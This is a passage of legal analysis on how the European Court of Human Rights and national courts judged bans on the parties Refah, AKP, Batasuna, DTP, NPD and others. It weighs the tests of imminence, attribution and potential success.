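Refah's lawyers had argued in Turkey that the party posed no "clear and present danger", the test used by the United States Supreme Court. The Grand Chamber applied a less demanding test, asking whether Refah could have threatened democracy when the Constitutional Court dissolved it. Based on the vote shares of 1995 and 1996 and the poll, it concluded that Refah had a "real potential to seize political power" without a coalition partner to hold it back. The Court reasoned that a party governing alone could establish the society it wanted, so Refah's chances of taking power made the danger "more tangible and more immediate".

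For this forecast to come true, Refah would have had to win power alone and then carry out its plans against resistance. The election results and the poll bear only on the first step. For the second, the judges relied on history, observing that religious fundamentalist movements had seized power in other states and imposed their model, and that Turkey had lived under a theocratic regime in Ottoman times. They did not estimate how far an elected Refah government would have got. It would have faced a constitutional ban on any proposal to amend the provision on the secular republic, a Constitutional Court that had closed more than a dozen parties, and an army that had removed governments before.

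The European Court also used "imminent" more loosely than people do in ordinary speech. The forecast was for a general election due around the beginning of 2001, about three years after the ban, and Refah was in opposition when the Constitutional Court ruled. An early election could have brought the danger nearer, but the European Court did not assess how likely one was. It seems to have considered the danger imminent because Refah had a good chance of winning the next election, whenever that was held.

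Judge Kovler, who otherwise agreed with most of the ruling, found it "rather strange" to see poll figures in a binding legal judgment. The majority had conceded that some polls are uncertain, but thought that the figures as a whole showed a considerable rise. That is a fair answer for the 38 per cent, which was close to the latest local result of 35 per cent. The 67 per cent forecast deserves much less trust, because Refah had gained about 5 points between the elections of 1991 and 1995 and would have had to gain another 29 in four years to rise from 38 to 67 per cent. The judgment does not describe the poll's sample or method. The 35 per cent is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Turkey held its nationwide local elections in 1994 and 1999, so the vote of November 1996 probably covered only part of the country.

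The Grand Chamber could have concluded that Refah might govern alone from the party's standing in early 1997, without the forecast. In a system that gives large parties extra seats, a party can govern alone with far less than half the vote, and in 2002 another party did so with about 34 per cent. By adding a speculative figure, the judges made a reasonable point easier to attack.

Refah's own record was harder to dismiss, because the party had led the government for about a year without tabling any bill to introduce Islamic law. The Turkish government replied that Refah had never governed alone, and the Grand Chamber agreed that it would have been unrealistic to expect such aims in a programme negotiated with a centre-right partner. This is true, so a year of moderation in coalition is weak evidence of moderate aims, but it is still evidence. If a court discounts everything a party does in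 coalition because its partner had a veto, the party can show by its conduct that its aims are moderate only after it governs alone, which the ban is meant to prevent.

The age of the speeches raises a similar problem. Erbakan had called for several legal systems in 1993, nearly five years before the ban. The Grand Chamber considered the speeches anyway because a party's policy may become clear only as statements accumulate over the years, and because its chances of carrying out that policy may grow in the meantime. The second reason explains why a speech that seemed harmless when a party was on 17 per cent may matter when it reaches 38. The Court needed other evidence that the party still wanted what its chairman had wanted in 1993, and for this it relied on more recent remarks and on the fact that Refah had never disowned the old ones.

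The Grand Chamber gave Turkey considerable freedom to choose when to act. It would not criticise the authorities for failing to act earlier, when the danger had not taken shape, or for refusing to wait until Refah governed alone. Moe concludes that the Court in effect allowed a rather wide margin while describing it as narrow. Some details support him. Besides getting the number of seats wrong, the Grand Chamber identified a mayor whose speech it relied on first as Şükrü Karatepe of Kayseri and later as Recai Karatepe of Konya.

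### Whose words counted

Both sides accepted that neither Refah's constitution nor its coalition programme contained anything undemocratic. The case rested entirely on what seven politicians had said and done: the chairman, two vice-chairmen, three members of parliament and a mayor.

The Grand Chamber readily attributed Erbakan's words to the party, because the public takes a chairman's statements on sensitive political subjects as the party's view unless he says otherwise, which Erbakan had not done. It applied the same reasoning to the vice-chairmen. The other four had won office as Refah candidates, and voters would take their speeches as a guide to what the party wanted, so the Court attributed their words to the party too. It considered such speeches potentially more effective than abstract phrases in a programme, and held that they are attributable to the party unless it distances itself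 from them.

Refah promoted at least one such speech. In 1993, Hasan Hüseyin Ceylan told the "imperialist West" and its Turkish imitators that they would die at the hands of the people of a provincial town. Refah later secured his election to parliament, and its local branches showed the speech on video. Showing the video was deliberate, so it is stronger evidence than silence, since a party with more than four million members can easily overlook a speech.

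Refah did expel three of the deputies after the prosecutor had applied for the ban. The Turkish judges regarded this as an attempt to escape the penalty, and the Grand Chamber agreed that the party had not decided freely. The Chamber's three dissenters, Judges Fuhrmann, Loucaides and Bratza, thought the expulsions deserved some weight. Turkey's law on political parties provided that such proceedings would lapse if the party expelled the offending member within thirty days. Refah had followed this procedure, but the expulsions did not help it. The Court's reasoning leaves a party little chance to correct itself once a case has begun, though it can still protect itself by acting earlier.

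### Plural legal systems, sharia and force

The third question was what kind of society Refah wanted. In March 1993 Erbakan told parliament that "there must be several legal systems" and that citizens should choose among them. That October he gave the example of marriage, saying that a Muslim could marry before a mufti, an Islamic legal scholar, and a Christian in church. Refah's lawyers presented this as an extension of freedom of contract. The judges thought such a system would sort everyone by religion and grant rights according to religious community, so the state would no longer guarantee individual rights impartially.

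Kovler regretted that his colleagues had not examined the idea of plural legal systems more closely. Legal scholars have long studied legal pluralism, and some constitutional systems allow minorities their own rules on personal status, mainly in private and family life. How such arrangements affect people depends largely on whether they can leave their community's law and which rights the state guarantees regardless of it. The speeches the Court quoted contain little about either, so the judges drew on Ottoman history, in which Islamic law had governed Muslims while other communities kept their own rules. The Ottoman example also answered Refah's objection that nobody could want both sharia and plural legal systems.

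The evidence that the party intended to introduce sharia was uneven. One deputy, İbrahim Halil Çelik, had said in May 1997, "I will fight to the end to introduce sharia", and Ceylan had called sharia the solution for the country, but Erbakan had promised only a "just order". The Grand Chamber admitted that this phrase had several possible meanings but read it together with the deputies' remarks. It adopted the Chamber's view that sharia is "stable and invariable" and leaves no place for political pluralism or the development of public freedoms. It concluded that sharia is incompatible with the fundamental principles of democracy.

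Refah had warned that such reasoning would separate "Christian democrats" from "Muslim democrats". The Grand Chamber replied that a party inspired by religious morality is not inherently hostile to democracy. It also distinguished individual conscience, which the Convention protects, from private law, which governs everyone. It said a state may refuse to apply religious rules that discriminate against women, such as those allowing polygamy or privileging men in divorce and inheritance.

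That last argument would have been enough, because a party that wants to make such rules binding attacks equal rights, whatever its religion. But the claim that sharia never changes is about the history of Islamic law, and the Court cited no scholarship for it. Kovler called sharia the legal expression of a tradition more than a thousand years old, with excesses like any other complex system. Moe objects more sharply that the judges equated Muslim thought with the views of a fundamentalist minority. The sweeping claim also made the Court's task too easy, since it no longer had to find out which rules Refah meant to introduce.

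The references to force were more alarming. In April 1994 Erbakan asked whether the transition to the just order would be peaceful or "by bloodshed". Çelik threatened that blood would flow if the government closed the religious schools, and added that he would like blood to flow. The Chamber noted it was undisputed that Refah had so far pursued its aims by legitimate means. But in both judgments the Court held that the speeches left open the use of force, and that the leaders had not cleared up the ambiguity by promptly distancing themselves from the speeches.

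Despite his criticism, Moe accepts that some of these remarks could only be threats against secularists, and that a "slender case" for a ban might have rested on them alone. Such a case would have let the Court avoid generalising about Islam, but it would have been hard to win because it would have relied on a few speeches from a party that had left office peacefully.

### Proportionality, and the judges who disagreed

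After finding a pressing social need, the Court still had to decide whether the ban was proportionate. German law has no separate proportionality test for party bans, as the Federal Constitutional Court later held. The Grand Chamber pointed out that only five Refah deputies had lost their seats and the other 152 had stayed in parliament. The leaders' exclusion from party politics would end after five years, and the party's confiscated assets were worth little. The German court had been much harsher in 1952, when it removed all the SRP's deputies.

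The three dissenters in the Chamber replied that the applicant was the party, which had lost its identity and its property whatever became of its deputies. There is also a tension in the majority's argument. The majority found the ban proportionate because it was mild. But if Refah's politicians were dangerous because they might soon govern alone, a ban that left 152 of them in parliament, free to start again under another name, did little to remove the danger.

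The dissenters disagreed mainly about the evidence. They went through the twelve acts and statements one by one and found none that could justify dissolving the party. The majority of the European Court of Human Rights' Chamber had conceded that several of these posed no imminent threat: the encouragement of headscarves, the Ramadan working hours, a reception for religious leaders and a minister's visit to a colleague in prison. It counted them anyway because they were consistent with an unavowed plan for a religious state.

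Behaviour that is consistent with a hidden religious aim is weak evidence of one when people without that aim often behave the same way. Ministers from the centre-right party had also agreed to the Ramadan hours, and secular governments had taken similar decisions since 1981. The dissenters were right about these items. They were less convincing about the violent speeches, which they treated as matters for individual prosecution even though Refah had promoted some of the speakers.

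The dissenters' main objection was that there was no compelling evidence that Refah had taken steps towards undemocratic aims, before or after entering government. The majority considered an undemocratic aim and a real chance of power enough. The main question in the case is therefore whether courts should require evidence of such steps before banning a party. With this requirement, courts will ban fewer harmless parties, but they may have to wait until a hostile party already controls ministries and appointments. Without it, they can act in time, but they must rely on a forecast and on their own reading of old speeches.

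The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights accepted the ban by 17 votes to none. Two judges from the Chamber's majority sat in the Grand Chamber but none of its dissenters did, so the unanimity did not come from changing the dissenters' minds. Across both rulings, 19 of the 22 different judges who considered the ban accepted it, a large majority but closer than the Grand Chamber's vote suggests.

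### The Virtue Party and the AKP

Refah's politicians had prepared for the ban by founding the Virtue Party in December 1997, while the case was pending. Most of the remaining deputies joined it, and it won about 15 per cent of the vote in the general election of April 1999. The Constitutional Court dissolved Virtue too in June 2001, weeks before the Chamber ruled on Refah.

The movement then split. Erbakan's loyalists founded one party, and a reformist group around Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, a former Refah mayor of Istanbul, founded the Justice and Development Party (AKP) in August 2001. The AKP presented itself as conservative rather than Islamist and supported membership of the European Union. In November 2002 it won about 34 per cent of the vote and nearly two thirds of the seats. When the Grand Chamber delivered its judgment three months later, the state defending Refah's ban had a single-party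 government led by former Refah politicians. The prime minister, Abdullah Gül, had served as a minister under Erbakan.

The AKP won 47 per cent of the vote in July 2007 (Alpay 2009, *Turkish Politics in 2008*). In March 2008 the chief prosecutor asked the Constitutional Court to close the party, alleging that it was a centre of anti-secular activities. Just over a month earlier, parliament had amended the constitution to let women wear headscarves at universities. The prosecutor also wanted to bar 71 of the party's politicians, including Erdoğan, who was by then prime minister.

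On 30 July 2008, six of the eleven judges voted to close the AKP, one fewer than the required seven, according to Human Rights Watch's *turkey party case shows need reform* (2008). Four voted to cut the party's state funding, and one voted to reject the case. The court halved the party's funding for that year. The court's president, Haşim Kılıç, who had dissented in the Refah case, cast the vote for rejection but called the result "a very strong warning", as quoted in Reuters' *Turkish court rules against closing AK Party*. In its full reasons, published that October, the court held that the AKP had been a focal point of anti-secular activities but that these did not warrant closure, according to the Turkey Analyst (2008).

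Under the Strasbourg test, the AKP's strength could not have protected it from closure. It already governed alone, so it had the power that the Grand Chamber had feared Refah would gain. But every party that governs alone has that power, and the case therefore depended on what the AKP wanted and how serious its acts were. The Turkish judges could examine more than five years of AKP government, a record that Refah never had the chance to build. Even with this better evidence of the party's conduct, they disagreed about its intentions and divided six to five on closure.

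The result depended on the voting rule, since a bare majority would have closed the governing party. It also depended on a prosecutor's decision to apply for the closure. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, found in *Legal provisions for prohibition of political parties differ from European standards* (2009) that Turkey's grounds for a ban went beyond those that the European Court recognised. It also found that Turkey's way of starting a case was more arbitrary and less subject to democratic control than was common in Europe. In Germany, only elected bodies and governments can apply for a ban.

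Later elections cannot show whether the judges were right to forecast that Refah could win power alone, because the ban and the pressure from the army had changed the choice before the voters. Politicians from Refah did win power alone within five years of the ban, but they did so with a different programme and after the movement had split. The Virtue Party's 15 per cent in 1999 is evidence against the forecast, but it has the same limitation.

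The other half of the forecast, that Refah would have imposed religious law, is even harder to judge. The AKP introduced neither sharia nor plural legal systems. Supporters of the ban can argue that two dissolutions taught these politicians moderation, which is consistent with the split of 2001. Opponents can argue that the politicians had never been as radical as their speeches, and Erbakan's cautious year in office fits this explanation. Deciding between the two would require seeing what Refah would have done with a majority, which the ban made impossible.

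Turkish democracy weakened badly under Erdoğan, and some people see his concentration of power as proof that the six judges who voted to ban his party, the AKP, in 2008 were right. But the damage came mainly through control over the courts and the media and through a powerful presidency, which is a different danger from the attack on secularism that the prosecutor had alleged. The failed case may even have made matters worse. *Why Party Bans Often Don't Work* (O'Donohue and Tecimer, 2024) treats it as an attempt that backfired. If that is right, the AKP's later record is partly a result of the case and cannot serve as independent evidence of how dangerous the party was in 2008.

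## Small parties at the European Court of Human Rights

In the Refah case, the European Court of Human Rights saw an imminent danger partly because the party had a good chance of governing alone. Most parties whose bans have come before the Court had no such chance. The Court has still upheld bans on some of them because they supported terrorism. It has rejected bans on parties it considered peaceful and democratic, and their weakness played little part in its reasoning. The four rulings below leave open whether a state may ban a weak, peaceful party that does want to end democracy.

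### The United Communist Party of Turkey

Two Turkish left-wing parties merged in June 1990 to form the United Communist Party. Ten days later, while the party was preparing for a general election, the chief prosecutor applied to have it dissolved. The Constitutional Court dissolved it in July 1991 because its name contained the word "communist", which the law on political parties prohibited, and because its programme referred to a Kurdish and a Turkish nation, which the judges regarded as encouraging separatism. The judges rejected the claim that the party wanted one class to dominate the others, and found that the party met the requirements of democracy.

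In *Case of United Communist Party of Turkey and Others v. Turkey* (1998), nineteen judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously held that banning the party violated Article 11. The Court found that the party's name alone could not justify such a drastic measure. The party's programme called for Turks and Kurds to live together within Turkey's borders and for all sides to renounce violence. The Court saw no reason to obstruct a group that wanted to debate the subject by democratic means.

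The Strasbourg judges accepted that a programme can conceal a party's real aims, so a court should compare it with what the party does. They said the United Communist Party had not had time to do anything. That is a slight exaggeration, since thirteen months passed between the prosecutor's application and the ban, but nobody produced evidence of any activity in those months that contradicted the programme. In the SRP case, the German judges had used the party's behaviour to discredit its vague programme. Without such behaviour to consider, the Strasbourg judges accepted the United Communist Party's programme as genuine.

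They did not discuss how many votes the party might win. Turkey had argued that the Convention does not require a risk of violence to be "real, current or imminent" when the state's territory or security is at stake. The Court replied only that the party's democratic aims distinguished its case from those Turkey had cited, so the Court did not decide whether a danger had to be imminent.

The judges also distinguished the party from the KPD, whose complaint the European Commission of Human Rights had dismissed in 1957, and so left that decision standing. But while the Commission had gone straight to Article 17, the Court said in 1998 that it would first review a ban under Article 11, including whether it was necessary, and only then decide whether Article 17 applied.

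### Ilinden-Pirin in Bulgaria

The United Macedonian Organisation Ilinden-Pirin was a small party in south-western Bulgaria that campaigned for recognition of a Macedonian minority. Bulgaria's Constitutional Court declared it unconstitutional in February 2000, as a threat to the country's territorial integrity. In October 2005 the European Court of Human Rights found that the ban violated Article 11. It held that even a call for autonomy or secession does not justify dissolving a party that pursues its goal peacefully and does not reject democracy.

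The European Court of Human Rights observed that Ilinden-Pirin had no real chance of bringing about political change. It referred to its 2002 judgment in *Yazar and Others v. Turkey*, in which it found that Turkey had violated the Convention by dissolving the People's Labour Party, founded in 1990.

The Court's remark about Ilinden-Pirin's weakness probably made no difference to the outcome. The party's programme was peaceful, so on the Court's own reasoning the Convention would still have protected it if it had won 40 per cent of the vote in its region. A state also may not dissolve a party because it is weak. In 2011 the Court found that Russia had violated Article 11 by dissolving the Republican Party for having too few members and regional branches.

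A party that wins in Strasbourg may still not regain its place in politics. Bulgarian law did not allow Ilinden-Pirin to reopen the proceedings before the Constitutional Court, as the European Court of Human Rights recorded in a later case, so its followers applied in 2006 to register it again. The Bulgarian courts refused, and in 2011 the European Court found another violation. The United Communist Party had claimed 20 million French francs for its losses but received nothing, because the judges would not speculate about the contributions and public funding it might have had. A large party can usually regroup under a new name, as Refah's politicians did, but a small one may not survive the years of litigation. A mistaken ban may therefore do more lasting damage to a small party that was never dangerous than to a large one.

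### Batasuna and ETA

Herri Batasuna, a Basque separatist party, contested Spanish elections from 1979. The armed organisation ETA killed more than 800 people in its campaign for Basque independence. In 1997 Spain's Supreme Court imprisoned 23 members of Herri Batasuna's national leadership for collaborating with an armed organisation. Successor parties followed, including Batasuna in 2001. Their electoral alliance won about 10 per cent of the vote in that year's Basque regional election, which gave it influence in the region but no prospect of governing Spain.

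A Spanish law of June 2002 allowed the Supreme Court to dissolve parties that repeatedly and seriously supported terrorism. The Constitutional Court insisted that the law did not establish militant democracy in the sense of requiring parties to accept the constitution. A party could pursue any goal that was not itself a crime, as long as its activities respected democratic principles and other people's rights. Article 21(2) of Germany's Basic Law, by contrast, allows a party's aims to count toward banning it.

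The Supreme Court unanimously dissolved the parties in March 2003. It found that ETA had directed Herri Batasuna since the party's creation, partly by controlling leadership appointments through a satellite organisation. It also found that Herri Batasuna and its successors were in reality a single body. To avoid applying the law retroactively, the court relied on conduct after the law took effect, most of it from the eight weeks before a judge suspended Batasuna's activities in late August 2002. Batasuna's leaders headed a demonstration where people shouted "long live ETA military". One of its regional deputies called ETA "an organisation conscious of the need to use every means possible" against the state. The party also refused to condemn a bombing in Santa Pola that killed two people.

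Batasuna replied that many of these incidents were ordinary political speech, that some of the evidence came only from press reports, and that courts had acquitted several of the people involved. It argued that courts should dissolve only parties that seriously endanger the survival of the democratic system. The 2002 law provided no milder sanction than dissolution.

In *Herri Batasuna and Batasuna v. Spain* (2009), seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously upheld Spain's ban on both parties. They accepted the Spanish courts' finding that the parties were linked to ETA and held that, after decades of terrorism in the Basque Country, this link was objectively a threat to democracy. They also agreed that refusing to condemn violence can amount to tacit support in such circumstances, although the ban did not rest on that refusal alone. They did not consider the parties'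 votes, seats or chances of entering government. Their proportionality review is only a few lines long and mostly repeats the finding that the threat was considerable.

The Strasbourg judges concluded, oddly, that the parties advocated a model of society incompatible with democracy. The Spanish courts had based the case on conduct and did not object to Basque independence as a goal, and the Strasbourg judges noted that various separatist parties operated lawfully in Spain. Batasuna was undemocratic because it supported killing people to achieve independence. By describing this support as a model of society, the judges applied a test that the Court had developed for Refah's aims to a case about means.

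The Court later accepted a ban on a party less directly linked to violence. *Eusko Abertzale Ekintza Accion Nacionalista Vasca v. Spain*, an entry in Law and Pluralism's case-law database, summarises the January 2013 ruling. Spain had banned Accion Nacionalista Vasca (ANV), a Basque party, because it collaborated politically and economically with a party the courts had already dissolved over its ties to ETA. In the Batasuna case, ANV had appeared as the lawful organiser of a tribute to civil war fighters.

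### The Democratic Society Party

Turkey's pro-Kurdish Democratic Society Party (DTP) was weak nationally but strong in the Kurdish south-east. In 2007 it entered parliament with about twenty deputies, who had stood as independents to avoid the ten per cent vote threshold for parties. The Constitutional Court dissolved it in December 2009 over alleged ties to the PKK, an armed Kurdish organisation, and removed two of its deputies from parliament.

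On 12 January 2016 the European Court found that Turkey had violated freedom of association and the right to free elections by dissolving the Party for a Democratic Society (DTP), which sought a political solution to the Kurdish question. According to Law and Pluralism's *Party for a Democratic Society (DTP) and Others v. Turkey*, the judges held that only very serious violations, such as those that threaten political pluralism or the fundamental principles of democracy, can justify a ban. The Court accepted that some members' speeches and acts could be seen as indirect support for terrorism, and that the party had not distanced itself from them. But it considered their likely effect too limited to justify dissolving the whole party.

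The Court had reached the opposite result in Batasuna, although both cases concerned a regional party, an armed separatist group and a failure to condemn violence. The main difference was the evidence. The Spanish courts had found that ETA created and directed the Basque parties, and the Strasbourg judges accepted this finding. Against the DTP, they saw mainly the words and acts of individual members. They also took proportionality more seriously in 2016, asking how much harm the conduct was likely to do. In neither case did they ask how likely the party was to win an election.

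### "Sufficiently and reasonably imminent"

The judges in 2009 cited the paragraph of the 2003 Refah judgment that refers to a "sufficiently imminent" risk, but they wrote "sufficiently and reasonably imminent". They also reduced the three questions in that paragraph to two by merging attribution into the question about the party's model of society.

It is unclear whether the new adverb makes the test stricter. "Reasonably imminent" could mean that a reasonable observer must expect the danger soon, which would require better evidence. It could also mean "fairly near", which would require less. The judges did not explain the addition or announce a change to the test. They issued the judgment in French, so the difference may come from the translation.

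Another difference in wording might matter more to parties accused of minor offences. The 2009 judgment went back to the stricter phrase of the first Refah ruling, which required a party's means to be legal "in every respect". Batasuna's conduct was so serious that the phrase made no difference in that case.

The European Court of Human Rights applied the test without answering the question about imminence separately. It pointed to the link with ETA, to decades of attacks and to a climate of confrontation that could again disrupt public order. Because the violence was already under way, the court had little need to predict it. No later judgment, including any from 2025 or 2026, appears to have changed the test.

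### Violence in place of votes

| Party | Aims, in the Court's view | Support for violence | Role of the party's chances | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Communist Party, 1998 | democratic | none | not discussed | violation |
| Ilinden-Pirin, 2005 | compatible with democracy | none | a further reason against the ban | violation |
| Batasuna, 2009 | incompatible with democracy | extensive | not discussed | upheld |
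| DTP, 2016 | a political solution to the Kurdish question | limited | not decisive | violation |

The Court accepted Refah's real chance of power and Batasuna's link to ETA, which killed people, as evidence of danger. A party with little chance of power can therefore still be judged dangerous if it supports violence.

A single principle could explain this, namely that a state may ban a party that is likely to do serious harm to democracy soon. A party can do that harm by winning an election or by helping people who kill politicians. If a councillor resigns because she fears for her life, she and her voters have lost political freedom, whatever Batasuna's share of the vote. The DTP ruling fits this principle well, because the judges asked how much harm the members' conduct was likely to do.

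The Court's general formula from the Refah case fits less well with a test based on danger, because it withdraws protection from a party whose leaders incite violence, whatever the effect of the incitement. If the chairman of a forty-person party praises bombings by a group that has never heard of him, the danger gives little reason to dissolve the party, but a ban is possible if incitement forfeits protection. The Batasuna judgment is closer to forfeiture, because the judges never asked whether dissolving the party would make ETA less able to kill or intimidate people. The 2013 ruling is even harder to explain by danger alone, unless the second party's help made a real difference to the violence.

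Violence can reasonably be treated as a separate ground, because judges can establish what a party's leaders said about a bombing more reliably than they can predict an election in four years' time. A party can also avoid this kind of ban by keeping away from violence, but it has little control over whether a court considers its electoral prospects dangerous. The Carter Center, an American election-monitoring organisation, summarises the European standard as allowing a state to ban a party that either advocates violence or poses a realistic and imminent threat to democracy. It also reproduces the Venice Commission's stricter guideline, which allows bans only on parties that use or advocate violence to overthrow the democratic order. Refah's ban would have been doubtful under that guideline, since it rested largely on the party's plans for society.

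The Carter Center's two alternatives describe the case law better than a single principle, though the DTP ruling brings them closer by requiring conduct that is violent or sympathetic to violence to have some weight. Neither alternative clearly covers a party that rejects violence, wants to abolish democracy and has no prospect of power. The United Communist Party and Ilinden-Pirin were weak, but the Court did not think they wanted to abolish democracy. The nearest precedent is still the 1957 decision on the KPD. But since 1998 the Court has said it will examine necessity first, so a government defending such a ban today would have to show plausible evidence that a party with almost no voters posed an imminent risk.

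## The National Democratic Party: no ban in 2017, no funding in 2024

For sixty years after the KPD judgment, German law allowed the Federal Constitutional Court to ban a party with no prospect of success, but the Court never did so. It reconsidered the rule in the case of the National Democratic Party (NPD). A first attempt to ban the NPD failed in 2003 because state informants sat in the party's leadership. A second failed in 2017 because the party was too weak. Parliament then created a milder sanction, and in January 2024 the Court used it to exclude the party, by then renamed Die Heimat ("The Homeland"), from public funding for six years.

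### Informants in the leadership

The Federal Government, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat applied to ban the NPD in 2001. By then the intelligence services had informants throughout the party, including its executive committees. This divided the judges, according to Schuldt's 2018 German Law Journal article *Mixed Signals of Europeanization*. Three of them thought it was no longer possible to distinguish the party's own will from the state's influence, and feared that the services might learn the party's defence strategy. The other four wanted to continue, but that required a two-thirds majority, so on 18 March 2003 the Court discontinued the case without deciding whether the NPD was unconstitutional.

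The informants were a problem for the evidence as well as for the fairness of the trial. If a paid informant on the executive committee drafts an antisemitic leaflet, the leaflet is poor evidence of what the party wants.

In November 2011 Germans learned that a neo-Nazi trio, the National Socialist Underground, had carried out murderous attacks on migrants and others over several years. Calls to ban the NPD revived, but the Federal Government and the Bundestag declined to apply again because the 2003 decision had set such high hurdles. The Bundesrat applied alone in December 2013.

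The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) set out what the state must do about informants when it seeks to ban a party. The state must withdraw its agents and cut its ties with informants in the party's federal and state executive committees, at the latest when it announces that it intends to apply for a ban. It may not base its application on material that informants helped to create, and it may not spy on the party's legal strategy. It may keep watching the party in other ways.

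A serious breach of these rules normally ends the case, but the Court allowed an exception where the need to protect the constitution clearly outweighs the breach. A dangerous party might therefore be banned despite a procedural fault that would end the case against a weak one.

The Bundesrat produced written assurances, many of them from interior ministers, that no informant had sat in the NPD's leadership since at least 6 December 2012. The NPD objected that the state had blacked out parts of the documents. The judges accepted the assurances, partly because a minister who gave a false one would have risked his career and the case. Only the state could fully check the assurances, but the NPD had offered no serious evidence to the contrary.

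### What the NPD wanted

The Court reduced the free democratic basic order from the eight principles of the SRP judgment to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. This core is narrower than the "eternity clause" in Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, which also protects principles such as the republic and the federal system from amendment. A party may therefore campaign for constitutional changes that parliament cannot lawfully make.

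Schuldt calls this result stunning and suspects that the European Court of Human Rights influenced it. In a 1998 case about Turkey's Socialist Party, that court had held that a party's programme can conflict with the present structure of a state and still be compatible with democracy. The German judges did not mention this influence when they defined the core. Schuldt also points out that they did not need a narrower definition to decide the case.

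The NPD clearly fell outside even the narrow core. Its programme reserved family benefits and land ownership for Germans and called for a law to send foreigners home. Its executive committee wrote in a 2012 brochure that no document could turn an African or an Asian into a German. During the 2009 federal election campaign, the Berlin branch told 22 politicians from immigrant families by letter to prepare for their "journey home". In a television interview, a deputy chairman told a German journalist from an immigrant family that people like her would receive a deportation order, but could take their movable belongings and would get compensation for the rest.

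The Court concluded that the NPD would make people's legal equality depend on their descent, which violates human dignity. The party would also deny citizens without the required descent an equal say in politics, which violates democracy. Its programme was not clear enough to prove its hostility to democracy, so the judges relied on speeches and articles by its leaders.

In 2017 the Court found that the NPD resembled the Nazi party in its ethnic idea of the people, its antisemitism and its contempt for parliament. Such a resemblance had been nearly decisive in the SRP case, but the Court now held that it was only evidence of a party's aims and could not replace any of the conditions for a ban.

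### Whose acts counted, and what the party did

The Court readily attributed statements by the NPD's leaders and youth organisation to the party, but it was much stricter about attributing violence. The Bundesrat pointed to 1,031 crimes against homes for asylum seekers in 2015, of which 177 were violent, and argued that the NPD had helped to create the climate for them. The Court did not count these crimes against the party because it required a specific link, such as material or organisational help, personal ties to the group responsible, or the participation of party members. Riots had followed NPD demonstrations in Dresden and Heidenau that summer, but nothing showed that the party had incited them.

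This caution makes sense, because otherwise almost any party that campaigns on a heated subject could be held responsible for crimes committed by strangers. It also weakened the Bundesrat's later argument that the party could succeed, since violence by the party would have counted as evidence for it.

The Court had no doubt that the NPD worked towards its aims. Under its "four pillar strategy", the party fought for minds, for the streets, for parliaments and for the "organised will", meaning a far right united under its own leadership. It trained its followers and tried to win acceptance by helping people with everyday matters before it talked about politics. In 2015 it held 192 events with more than 20 people each, which drew 23,000 people in total. The judges found that this was systematic action and a qualified preparation for abolishing the free democratic basic order. Under the 1956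 rule, that finding would have required them to ban the party.

### Measuring potentiality

The Court instead required specific and weighty indications that the party's success was at least possible. This test requires strong evidence but only a low probability of success. The Court gave no numbers, but a judge with solid evidence that a party has, say, one chance in twenty could find the test met, while a judge with only a vague fear that the party will probably win could not. The Court ruled out a ban if it is "entirely unlikely" that the party's actions will help to achieve its anti-constitutional aims.

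Judges are to assess a party's potential as a whole. The main factors, and what the Court found about the NPD, were as follows.

| Factor | Finding about the NPD |
|---|---|
| Membership and its trend | 28,000 in 1969, 7,014 in 2007, fewer than 6,000 by 2017 |
| Organisation and campaigning | branches in all sixteen states, but internal strife and small audiences |
| Finances | persistent problems |
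| Election results | 1.3% in the federal election of 2013, 1.0% in the European election of 2014 |
| Public offices | one seat in the European Parliament, none in the Bundestag or any state parliament, 367 municipal seats |
| Allies and influence in society | no coalition partners, occasional cooperation with other far-right groups |
| Strategy and means | systematic work with little effect |

The NPD had once been stronger in eastern Germany. It won 9.2 per cent in Saxony in 2004 but narrowly missed the five per cent hurdle there ten years later. In Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania it fell from 7.3 per cent in 2006 to 3.0 per cent in 2016. It held 367 of Germany's more than 200,000 municipal seats, or fewer than two in every thousand. It had won up to 27.2 per cent in individual municipalities, most of them with populations of a few thousand or less, but never more than 7 per cent in the surrounding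 districts.

Attendance at protests was more revealing than the election results. An anti-Islam movement in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania drew about 600 people to its events until the NPD's dominance became obvious, after which it drew about 120. In the Saxon town of Schneeberg, more than 1,500 people attended the first three marches against a home for asylum seekers, but only about 250 came to the fourth, where the NPD was more prominent. Many people evidently shared some of the party's hostility to asylum seekers but did not want to be associated with it.

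This supports the Court's view that the NPD could not turn public anger into power for itself, but the party's ideas might still spread through other organisations. Schuldt suggests that the NPD may have declined partly because a newer party, Alternative for Germany, was attracting voters with its opposition to immigration. The potentiality test measures what one organisation can achieve, and a weak party's aims may be more likely to succeed than the party itself.

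The Federal Constitutional Court described the NPD's success by democratic means as "entirely impossible" in its press release *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017). On the judges' view of the facts, the party was far below the threshold for a ban, so they did not have to decide exactly where that threshold lay.

### Violence and an "atmosphere of fear"

A party can also meet the test with no prospect of winning elections. The Court treats a party's use of force as a strong indication that it may succeed. The same applies if a party creates an "atmosphere of fear" that is likely to undermine free and equal participation in politics over the long term, even if it does so only in a limited area and without breaking the criminal law.

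The harm that violence does to its victims justifies this second route better than treating violence as evidence of likely success. A group of forty people who beat up their opponents is hardly closer to abolishing the constitution than a peaceful group of forty, but their victims have already lost some of their political freedom, whatever happens to the rest of the country. The Court gave this reason too, noting that force seriously interferes with equal participation.

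The NPD's record of violence was limited. The Bundesrat listed 57 convictions of party functionaries over 25 years, but many had no political background, and most concerned propaganda or petty crime. The Court counted 20 violent incidents involving members or supporters over more than ten years. It regarded most as scuffles around political events and found no general tendency to use force.

The judges also examined places the NPD was said to dominate. The party held only two of the 25 council seats in Anklam and two of 17 in Lübtheen, and both towns had active citizens' initiatives against the far right. In the tiny village of Jamel, right-wing extremists had become the majority, and the Court had no doubt that their ideas permeated the village. But it considered Jamel a special case that affected only a few people and did not show what the party could do in larger villages or towns.

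A resident of Jamel who opposes the far right may have lost as much freedom as someone in the same position in a city. If a "limited area" is enough, the Court should have explained how large it must be. The best defence of its conclusion is that dissolving a national party because of one village would be excessive. But the judges had ruled out a separate proportionality test, so they could address this concern only by deciding that the village was too small to count.

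The mayor of Tröglitz resigned after an NPD district councillor announced a demonstration that would march past his house. The Court accepted that the mayor might have felt threatened, but held that marching along an approved route does not in itself interfere with free and equal participation. Such interference requires behaviour that is objectively likely to restrict political freedom.

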